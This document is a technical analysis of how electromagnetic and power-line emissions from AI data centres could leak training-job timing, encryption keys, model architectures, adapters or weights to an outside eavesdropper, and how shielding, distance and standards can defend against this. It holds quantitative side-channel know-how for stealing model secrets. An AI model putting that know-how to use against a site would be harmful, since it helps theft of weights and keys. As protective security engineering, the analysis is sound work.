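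Energy storage in the rack avoids most of the waste. *EasyRider* (2026) combines capacitors, inductors and batteries so that when a rack's power suddenly drops by 80 per cent, its draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. That would hide steps a second or two long. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a similar filter for each rack. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), capacitor shelves can smooth changes lasting milliseconds to seconds, but changes lasting minutes need batteries for the whole site. The start and end of a long job are therefore the hardest events to hide. An owner can raise and lower the load slowly or run filler work between jobs, but the utility still meters the total.

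## Which secrets could be recovered at a given distance

The distance at which a secret can be intercepted depends on the secret's size as well as the strength of the signal. The start of a long training job is hard to hide partly because an eavesdropper needs very little information to notice it, whereas a model's weights run to trillions of bits. Information theory gives the maximum rate at which any receiver could collect that information.

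### The ceiling on what a receiver can learn

This rate is the channel capacity, which also limits what can leak along a power line. For a channel with random noise spread evenly over its bandwidth, it is

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

where C is in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz and the SNR is a plain ratio, not a figure in decibels. No receiver can reliably learn more than this, however good its software.

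For example, an SNR of −20 dB is a ratio of 0.01, and the base-two logarithm of 1.01 is about 0.0144, so a bandwidth of 1 MHz gives a ceiling of about 14 kilobits a second. At that rate, a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 18 years to receive, and a 256-bit encryption key about 18 milliseconds. At −40 dB the ceiling drops to about 144 bits a second, and the weights would take about 1,760 years and the key about 2 seconds.

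The table applies the formula to the reference case, in which one server emits as much as the law allows behind an ordinary wall.

| Distance in open air | SNR | Ceiling | 256-bit key | Trillion 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 20 dB | 6.7 Mbit/s | 0.04 ms | 2 weeks |
| 120 m | 0 dB | 1 Mbit/s | 0.3 ms | 3 months |
| 1.2 km | −20 dB | 14 kbit/s | 18 ms | 18 years |
| 12 km | −40 dB | 144 bit/s | 2 s | 1,760 years |

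The reference case has an interception range of 120 metres because it requires the signal to be as strong as the noise. Channel capacity has no such threshold, so an eavesdropper beyond 120 metres could still learn something, but more slowly. The last row can also apply close to the hall, because one device among 10,000 has an SNR of about −40 dB if the eavesdropper can't separate it from its neighbours.

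### Why leakage stays far below the ceiling

The table overstates what someone 120 metres away could recover. Its figures imply that they could copy a trillion-weight model in three months, but a channel reaches its capacity only when the sender encodes the message to suit the noise, and a GPU does no such encoding. Each weight affects the emission only through its product with an input, and the chip computes thousands of such products at once.

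The table also counts the carrier as useful signal. If the data-bearing part is 30 dB weaker, the ceiling at 120 metres falls from 1 megabit a second to about 1,400 bits a second, and the weights would take about 176 years to recover. Much of the remaining signal is repetition, which gives an eavesdropper no new information once they know the pattern of a layer's memory traffic.

Averaging does not increase the information received per second, because a hundred aligned copies improve the SNR a hundredfold but take a hundred times as long to collect as one.

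The *Kraken* experiment shows how far an attack's data rate can fall below the theoretical ceiling. Horvath and colleagues used 2 million recordings to rank the candidates for a single weight, and identifying the right one would yield about 12 bits. They don't say how long each recording took, but at 100 a second the whole set would take five and a half hours, giving a rate of 0.0006 bits a second. Even at a signal-to-noise ratio of −40 dB, the ceiling for the 2 MHz band they recorded is about 290 bits a second, several hundred thousand times higher. The gap would narrow if the same recordings could reveal many weights.

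An eavesdropper could raise the ceiling in several ways:

- **Using a wider band.** This helps only with emissions that fill the extra bandwidth, such as the pulses of digital circuits. If the SNR were −20 dB across a full gigahertz, the ceiling would be a thousand times higher, and the 18 years would shrink to about a week.
- **Adding receivers.** Ten receivers with independent noise improve the SNR tenfold. At −20 dB this raises the ceiling almost as much, and the 18 years become less than two.
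- **Listening to many GPUs.** Masking limits each of 10,000 devices to about 144 bits a second, but together they could leak 1.4 megabits a second. If every device revealed something different about the same model, the weights would take about two months.

An owner therefore can't treat 1,760 years as a guarantee. The stronger protection is the difficulty of turning an emission into weights at all.

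### How much each secret requires

The next table ranks the secrets in a hall by size. The sizes are rough, and the times are the shortest that channel capacity allows at a bandwidth of 1 MHz.

| Secret | Approximate size | At −20 dB | At −40 dB | How often it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a job is running | 1 bit | Under 0.1 ms | 7 ms | Continuously |
| A job's timing and scale | 100 bits | 7 ms | 0.7 s | Every step |
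| An encryption key | 256 bits | 18 ms | 2 s | Many times while in use |
| A model's architecture | 3,000 bits | 0.2 s | 21 s | Every run |
| A 500-word reply | 11,000 bits | 0.8 s | 76 s | Usually once |
| A fine-tuned adapter | 160 million bits | 3 hours | 13 days | Every request |
| Full weights | 8 trillion bits | 18 years | 1,760 years | Every request |

For the secrets in the first two rows, the time needed depends on the job, because an eavesdropper has to watch several steps to measure their length, however strong the signal. These secrets are the most exposed at a distance because the GPUs' emissions add up. By the earlier estimates, a whole hall's emission falls to the noise floor between 390 metres and 1.2 km away for a receiver near flat ground. An eavesdropper can also use the strength of the combined emission to estimate roughly how many GPUs are working.

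A model's architecture is the largest secret that researchers have recovered from GPU emissions across a room. For an eavesdropper outside an ordinary wall, the earlier calculation gave a distance of about 2 metres, or 19 metres with 10,000 recordings averaged. The eavesdropper may need fewer than 3,000 bits, since choosing among 1,000 known models takes only 10. In *Spilling the Neural Tea* (April 2026), an essay on the blog Computer Architecture Today, the computer scientist Adnan Siraj Rakin writes that most practical applications use a version of some existing model, so recovering the architecture often means recognising which one.

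It is easier, however, to steal an architecture through an employee than by intercepting emissions. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that many employees need to know the design and that one of them could memorise it.

The ceiling matters most for a customer's text. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits to specify, so a model writing 50 tokens a second produces 850 bits a second. Ordinary text is predictable, so the true figure may be closer to 250, but that is still more than the 144 bits a second available at −40 dB. Even a perfect receiver would miss part of the reply. With a band 10 MHz wide, the ceiling would be 1,440 bits a second, and capacity alone would no longer rule out recovering the whole reply. None of the GPU experiments described earlier recovered a prompt or a reply. The closest result is the token count that Horvath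 and colleagues read from their recordings.

### From one weight to a whole model

According to Horvath and colleagues, side-channel attacks on GPUs before *BarraCUDA* had recovered model architectures but not weights. The effort needed to extend the *Kraken* test to a whole model depends mainly on whether the same set of recordings can be used to recover every weight.

If each weight needed its own 2 million recordings, recovering the billion weights of Llama 3.2 1B would require 2 × 10¹⁵ recordings. At 100 recordings a second, that would take about 630,000 years, and a trillion-weight model would take a thousand times longer.

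This may overstate the effort, because every pass through a model uses nearly all of its weights, and a long enough recording would contain traces of them all. If one set of 2 million recordings were enough, collecting it might take only hours or days, and computing would take most of the time. For each weight, a full search with no weights known in advance compares about 18 trillion combinations with 4,000 averaged recordings, which takes at least 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would spend about 70 seconds on each weight, or about 2,200 years on a billion weights and 2.2 million years on a trillion. Ten thousand accelerators would need over 200 years for a trillion weights.

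Even these figures rest on assumptions that favour the eavesdropper:

- The receiver is a metre from a single consumer card. At 10 metres, behind a wall that blocks 20 dB, the signal would be 40 dB weaker. The test would then need 20 billion recordings, which would take more than six years.
- The eavesdropper knows the numbers that enter every layer. After the first layer, these depend on all the earlier weights, so early mistakes would spoil the later predictions.
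- The eavesdropper can hold the rest of each sum constant from one run to the next. Horvath and colleagues suggest that doing this to a language model might require advanced techniques such as firing a laser at the chip, which nobody outside the building could do.
- Two million recordings are enough. They did not always put the true value first among 5,106 candidates, and in the full search many more wrong values would match by chance.
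- The owner doesn't change the weights in the meantime.

Some features of real models would make the task easier. Many services quantise their weights, storing them as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, and a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Horvath and colleagues add that developers usually scale each block of weights by its largest value, so an eavesdropper who knows the method knows that one weight in the block takes an extreme value.

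A thief may not need the whole model either. RAND advises companies to assume that a copy with 4 bits per weight would perform well, and warns that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input, might provide dangerous capabilities. If both are true, a thief would need only a trillion bits from a trillion-weight model of this kind. Intercepting them would take at least 2.2 years at −20 dB or 220 years at −40 dB.

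To slow theft over networks, RAND recommends that, at the fourth of its five security levels, hardware limit the output of systems that hold the weights to about 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. For a terabyte of weights, that is about 13 kilobits a second, close to the theoretical ceiling at −20 dB. The limit does not restrict emissions, but an eavesdropper would have to come close to that ceiling to extract data by radio as fast as the limit allows over the network.

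### Adapters and partial knowledge

Many companies customise an open model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the public weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, known as an adapter. Horvath and colleagues expect an eavesdropper to go after the adapter, which is much smaller than the full model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

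Recovering an adapter with 10 million weights would take one accelerator about 22 years, or 1,000 accelerators eight days, if one set of recordings could be used for every weight. The researchers therefore don't think the size of the search makes the attack impractical for someone with enough computing power. Other obstacles remain, including distance, secret inputs and the need to hold part of the sum constant. An owner can also merge the adapter into the original weights before running the model, so that there is no separate small calculation to intercept.

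Rakin is more pessimistic about recovering full weights, arguing in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can recover them reliably and at scale for a model with billions of parameters. He considers an exact copy practically impossible and says attackers should aim for a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same outputs for the inputs they care about.

Such an attacker might use emissions only to learn general facts about the weights, then use those facts to train a substitute model. Rakin's examples are how many weights are zero, how many bits each one uses and whether each is positive or negative. The signs alone would still be a lot of data, at one bit per weight, but sparsity and precision could be described in a few thousand bits. Rakin acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how much this information helps. The method may also require part of the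 original training data, which an outsider is unlikely to have. His essay is a personal view and mostly concerns attackers who run programs on the same machine as the target, so it is only indirect evidence about radio reception.

### Keys

A side channel could reveal a key that decrypts a model's weights, or one that lets an attacker log in to a system that holds them. RAND writes that many people consider it infeasible to leak the full weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and side channels so slow. That reasoning doesn't apply to short secrets such as passwords and keys, which are the target in most of RAND's examples of successful attacks. In one, researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000.

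A key is also easier to work out than a weight. With AES, the standard cipher for stored data and network traffic, an attacker can test each byte of the key separately. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes with 256 possible values each, so there are 8,192 candidates to test, compared with up to 18 trillion for one weight. The attacker can then check the recovered key by trying to decrypt something with it. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier work that attacked AES from the far field.

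Changing keys often gives only limited protection, because a busy server uses each key so many times. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a server that encrypts a gigabyte a second uses its key 62.5 million times a second. With a new key every hour, an eavesdropper could still average the signals from more than 200 billion uses. But each use lasts only nanoseconds and many overlap, so lining them up would require a wide bandwidth and a stronger signal than the chip is likely to radiate. There appears to be no public measurement of how far such a signal travels from a data-centre server.

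An eavesdropper who learned the key to a weight file would still need to steal the encrypted file, and RAND treats attacks of this kind as one step in a longer operation. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the key in protected hardware and decrypts the weights only there. This stops other software from reading the key, but the chip still produces emissions when it uses the key. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions then available for GPUs did not protect against physical attacks.

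Side-channel attacks were among the threats on which the 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed most. RAND's recommended protections against emissions start at its fourth security level, meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. At that level, RAND calls only for defence against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, for example by keeping servers away from untrusted devices and from thin walls shared with outsiders. The fifth level adds measures such as injected noise and random delays, and the protection the US government requires for top secret information. RAND gives no distances for either level.

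### Algorithmic secrets

A company's research ideas can be as short as a key. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, examines how companies could protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Some of the most valuable techniques fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so they have no "size defense". A 100-word description is about 5,000 bits, which could pass through the −40 dB channel in about half a minute.

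A GPU hall's emissions mostly don't reveal the techniques used to develop a model. For example, a new way to filter training data leaves little trace in the activity of the GPUs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish techniques that outsiders can infer from a system's behaviour, such as its response times, from those that are almost invisible. An eavesdropper outside a hall could probably learn about a technique only if it changed the timing of a training step or the order of a model's layers.

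They include side channels among 44 ways of stealing such secrets and propose shielding against emissions at their two highest security levels. The experts they consulted were much more worried about people, especially employees who give away information in conversations or at conferences. A description of a new technique is more likely to appear on a researcher's screen than in a GPU's emissions, and Kuhn's laptop test showed that a screen can be read from a few rooms away. For this kind of secret, the distance from the nearest public place to the researchers' offices may matter more than the distance to the hall.

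## From estimated range to the distance a site must control

To set a boundary, an owner decides which secret to protect and from which adversary, calculates the range at which that adversary could intercept it, adds a margin for the unknowns, and compares the result with the distance the site controls in each direction. If that distance is too short in any direction, the owner needs more land, more attenuation or weaker sources.

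### Choosing the secret and the adversary

The rhythm of a training job can be detected from far away through the air, and it also reaches the power grid, so smoothing the load is a better way to hide it than a fence. Distance is more useful for protecting secrets that take a stronger signal to recover, such as the architecture of an unreleased model or an encryption key.

The choice of adversary fixes the antenna gain, the receiver noise and the number of copies in the calculation. Jaikaran and Benson note that the equipment to detect emissions is easy to buy, but that researchers understand less about the skill an attack takes outside a laboratory. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume the strongest opponents, with operations comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of the public state of the art and work for years with up to $1 billion.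 Their standard is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach the fifth and highest of RAND's security levels by 2028 or 2029.

Such an opponent gains less from better equipment than from recording for longer. Compared with the reference case, an almost noiseless receiver adds about 4 dB and a dish twice as wide adds 6 dB. A server that repeats a computation once a second produces nearly 16 million copies in six months, which would add 32 dB to the 40 dB from 10,000 copies and multiply the free-space range by 40. Nobody has shown that an eavesdropper could keep copies aligned for that long. The owner therefore has to assume a limit on the number of aligned copies, and this assumption affects the result more than any other about the eavesdropper.

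### Adding a margin for the unknowns

The examples below use the 380-metre range calculated earlier for an eavesdropper who averages 10,000 aligned copies of a weak data signal.

The earlier illustration, with three terms each uncertain by 10 dB, gave a combined uncertainty of about 17 dB. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 1.28 standard deviations covers nine cases in ten. That is 22 dB. In free space a margin of m dB multiplies the distance by

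10^(m/20)

so 22 dB multiplies it by about 13, and 380 metres becomes 4.9 km. A circle of that radius covers 75 square kilometres, far more than most owners could buy.

This figure is also too cautious, because the reference case already puts the source at the legal limit. An owner should add the margin to a best estimate, since adding it to a worst case counts the same caution twice. If the best estimate were a server emitting 20 dB below the limit, the range would be 38 metres, and the 22 dB margin would raise it to about 490 metres.

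If engineers measured the server and the building to within about 3 dB each, only the data-bearing part of the emissions would still be uncertain by 10 dB. The combined uncertainty would fall to about 11 dB and the margin to 14 dB, which is a factor of 5 in distance. That margin is 8 dB smaller than one of 22 dB and would reduce the land the site must control by about 85 per cent.

### How much land a range needs

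In free space, every 6 dB of extra attenuation halves the distance at which emissions can be intercepted. Area grows with the square of distance, so every 10 dB cuts the land a site must control around a single rack tenfold. In the 380-metre case, that land is a circle of 45 hectares, and another 20 dB of shielding reduces it to less than half a hectare.

A real boundary must be at least the required distance from every rack. The last column of the table applies this to the earlier example of a hall 100 metres long and 30 metres deep, with racks as close as 2 metres to the walls.

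| Extra attenuation | Range | Circle around one rack | Land around the whole hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 m | 45 ha | 55 ha |
| 6 dB | 190 m | 11 ha | 16 ha |
| 10 dB | 120 m | 4.5 ha | 7.7 ha |
| 20 dB | 38 m | 0.45 ha | 1.6 ha |

Shielding saves less land as the range approaches the size of the hall, because the building itself takes up much of the remaining land. The first 20 dB saves about 53 hectares, and further shielding can save at most another 1.4.

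The same numbers allow a rough comparison between the cost of shielding and the cost of land. At an assumed $1 million a hectare, the 53 hectares would cost $53 million. If the hall is 8 metres high, its walls, roof and floor have an area of about 8,100 square metres. An owner would therefore break even on the extra 20 dB at about $6,600 per square metre of shield, including its doors, filters and vents. The break-even price would be lower on cheaper farmland, and the comparison would not apply to a city plot with no neighbouring land for sale.

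### Checking every direction

The controlled distance is rarely the same all the way round. In each direction, the owner needs the distance D from the nearest rack to the nearest place where someone could run a receiver without being stopped. With a range R and a margin m, both for a clear view in free space,

shortfall in dB = 20 log(R/D) + m

The table applies this to an invented site where R is 380 metres and the floor above the hall blocks 20 dB, as the outer walls do.

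| Nearest uncontrolled place | Distance | Shortfall without a margin | Shortfall with a 14 dB margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field beyond the owner's fence | 400 m | None | 14 dB |
| Public road | 150 m | 8 dB | 22 dB |
| Neighbour's warehouse | 60 m | 16 dB | 30 dB |
| Another company's office above the hall | 5 m | 38 dB | 52 dB |

Owning land does not always mean controlling it. A visitors' car park, a footpath with a right of way or a field that nobody patrols lies outside the controlled distance even if the site owns it. A neighbour's building can count as controlled if the neighbour agrees to let the site's guards inspect it.

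Neighbouring tenants are a problem in shared data centres, where another company's racks may be a few metres away. In an article on data centres abroad, Shah and Feldman, a former US Commerce Department official and a law student, argue that the United States should be wary of "who is renting the servers next door". They are concerned with theft and disruption in general, but a tenant with a locked cage and a legitimate reason to run electronic equipment is also well placed to receive emissions.

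The range also depends on the receiver's height. In the example, it is 380 metres from a height but only about 220 metres at street level. An owner who controls 250 metres may be safe from a receiver in a parked van but exposed to one in an office tower 300 metres away.

An owner usually can't control the air above the site either. But a small drone is a weaker threat than a tower because it can carry only a small antenna and has to land when its battery runs down. In the example, a drone with an antenna gain of 5 dB that listened for half an hour to a signal repeating once a second would have a range of only about 30 metres. That assumes the roof weakens the signal by 20 dB, which a roof full of ducts and air intakes may not do.

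### Making up a shortfall

Every decibel counts the same, wherever it comes from, so an owner can combine remedies. The shortfall at the warehouse is 30 dB, including the margin. To close it with land alone, the owner would have to control 1.9 km in that direction. Servers that radiate 10 dB less, together with another 20 dB of shielding, would close it with no land. Random delays, which RAND lists among its measures for the fifth security level, would reduce the shortfall by 20 dB if they limited the eavesdropper to 100 aligned copies instead of 10,000.

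The simplest way to control the office upstairs may be to rent it. Elsewhere, the best remedy depends on how the emission travels. For the magnetic fields of power converters, a few more metres of distance may cost less than thick steel shielding. Cables and pipes that cross the fence need filters, bonding or fibre however far away the fence is.

An owner may also shield only the machines that hold the secret. Thiergart and colleagues ask for shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, the 100 dB specification, for systems in a "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of a network that handles the most sensitive model weights. They leave open whether the racks need the full specification or a reduced one, and whether the enclave should have its own rack, room or building.

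At the invented site, racks with 52 dB of shielding would be enough even for the office upstairs. If an eavesdropper could align six months of copies, the requirement would rise to 84 dB, only slightly below the full specification. This suggests that the choice between a full and a reduced specification depends mostly on how long the owner thinks an eavesdropper can keep copies aligned, and on how close the nearest stranger is.

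### What breaks the calculation

The most direct way to defeat a controlled distance is to put a receiver inside the boundary. A small device left in a plant room 10 metres from the nearest rack, with the outer wall still in the way, could listen for weeks. Even with an antenna of no gain, it would receive a signal 12 dB stronger than a van with a 20 dB dish at 380 metres. Inside the hall, the signal would be another 20 dB stronger. Whoever planted the device would still have to collect the recordings or send them out, which gives guards a chance to find it.

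Controlling people and devices protects against this. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices from the areas that handle protected information, which they call Red Zones, and require two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. These rules do not cover the car park or the cooling yard, so the owner also has to search the land between the hall and the fence.

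A door left open can undo the shielding. Suppose the owner has raised the building's attenuation to 40 dB, which reduces the range to 38 metres. Opening a loading door 3 metres square in a wall 100 metres long and 8 metres high lowers the average loss through that wall to about 19.5 dB and increases the range to about 400 metres. If a receiver has a clear line of sight to a rack through the doorway, the wall doesn't weaken the signal, and the range is the free-space value of 3.8 km.

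How long the door stays open also matters. The eavesdropper in the example needs almost three hours if the signal repeats once a second, so a five-minute delivery reveals little, but a door propped open for an afternoon could give them enough time. Thiergart and colleagues require a vestibule with two interlocking doors at every entrance to a Red Zone, to stop intruders from following staff inside. If the builders shield both doors, the interlock also keeps a shielded door shut at all times.

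Building work weakens a shield more gradually. An electrician who runs a new cable through the wall, or a plumber who replaces a bonded metal pipe, can open a path for emissions that nobody notices, because the lights and cooling still work. Construction outside the fence can matter as much. If a ten-storey building goes up 300 metres from a site that relied on the flat-ground range of 220 metres, the site's boundary is no longer adequate.

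A new generation of servers that radiated 10 dB more would raise the range from 380 metres to 1.2 km. Its strongest emission might also fall at a frequency that the walls block less. An owner who replaces accelerators every few years therefore needs to repeat the calculation each time, preferably using measurements of a sample server taken before ordering thousands.

### Measuring the finished site

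The owner can replace the estimate of building loss with a measurement. Engineers place a transmitter of known strength where the racks will stand and compare the signal outside with the signal at the same distance in open air. The difference is the actual building's loss, including the effect of its joints, ducts and doors.

Estimates are a poor substitute because the public models differ so much. In the example, the two models compared earlier for buildings with coated glass would give ranges of about 110 and 950 metres.

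Measurement also works for heavy shielding, because a test transmitter can be much stronger than a server. One watt is 65 dB more than the reference case's source power. Through a 100 dB shield, a one-watt signal at 1 GHz would reach a receiver with a 1 kHz bandwidth 3 metres away at about −112 dBm, 27 dB above the receiver's noise floor.

Testers need to measure attenuation at many positions, because reflections strengthen the signal in some spots and cancel it in others a few centimetres away. They need to cover every side and the roof, since the worst leak may be on an untested side, and repeat the measurements at each frequency where the servers emit strongly. The owner should plan with the lowest attenuation found. The testers should also measure after the builders have finished, because late work such as hanging drywall can weaken the shield.

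The owner also needs to measure how much a server radiates while running real work, because an attenuation test doesn't show this. The two measurements replace estimates of the two terms that vary most between sites. The owner needs to repeat them after any change to the walls or the equipment.

### What AI security standards ask for

Thiergart and colleagues set the most specific requirements for AI sites. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a barrier without gaps. They prohibit windows except where safety codes require them, and those windows must not open and must have radio shielding. They also ask for shielding against radio emissions, dedicated power conditioning to prevent analysis of the power line, and layers of fencing and controlled areas that should influence the choice of site.

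The draft doesn't specify how much distance a site must control, and it lists the TEMPEST zone classification of Red Zones as an open question. Zoning sorts rooms by how much a signal weakens before it reaches uncontrolled space, so it would connect shielding to a boundary. Until that question is settled, one company could follow the draft with a fence 20 metres from the hall and another with a fence 500 metres away.

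The draft also requires TEMPEST countermeasures that follow NSA's 1992 test standard, but a private company can't derive a level of shielding from the released text. The power conditioning the draft calls for would not hide the rhythm of a training job unless it included energy storage.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft has the chief security officer or site security manager certify the company's own site, but they also question whether this provides real assurance compared with government accreditation. Measuring the attenuation would help, because an outside laboratory could repeat the test.

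Other standards require less. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It concludes that current data-centre standards "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls" except for classified work. It does not specify what would be sufficient, but it recommends starting from the controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets for high-impact systems, then adding what AI sites need.

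An owner who did this would have to add emission control deliberately. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes an optional one for emissions, which is not in the high-impact set. That control requires organisations to follow national emission policies according to the classification of their information. A company's model weights usually have no government classification, so it is unclear which policy would apply. Jaikaran and Benson found no uniform policy even among federal agencies. They report that the US standard for cryptographic modules mentioned TEMPEST in its 2001 edition but not in the 2019 one.

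Jaikaran and Benson see less need for new measures. They consider ordinary cyberattacks easier for most attackers and hardening expensive. They also describe data centres as already "physically distanced and hardened", but give no distances or attenuation figures. That description may fit a campus in open country, but a hall on a city street can have a pavement a few metres from its wall. Their point about cyberattacks is stronger, since copper walls do nothing to secure a weak network. It applies less to a company that has already closed off its network as thoroughly as Thiergart and colleagues propose, because an opponent who can't get in that way has more reason to listen from outside.

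NIST has not yet addressed the question. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST's draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) analyse threats to the computing environment of an AI data centre, but leave the site perimeter, the building and the power and cooling systems to a separate initiative. They mention side channels a few times, mostly as a risk between customers who share hardware, and do not discuss emanations. They conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards and best practices. The draft came out on 27 July 2026 and was open for comment until 25 September. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October.

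Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists TEMPEST among the ways to attack AI systems. He wants the government to fund the transfer of its emission-control technology into ordinary hardware design, and to study which existing facilities could be retrofitted. He also proposes small prototype sites that run models but do not train them, as a step towards full-scale sites.

A small site would avoid some of the difficulties described here because it needs less shielding, airflow and land. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies could already use proven technologies to build secure sites for running models, although limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for general use.

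Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities at the fifth security level would cost tens of billions of dollars, but that covers everything from construction to counterintelligence. There appears to be no public cost figure for emission control alone at an AI site. Timing may affect the cost more than the choice of materials. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add such protections at short notice and must plan facility construction years ahead. An owner can still pay to shield racks in an existing hall, but the land next to it may already have been sold.
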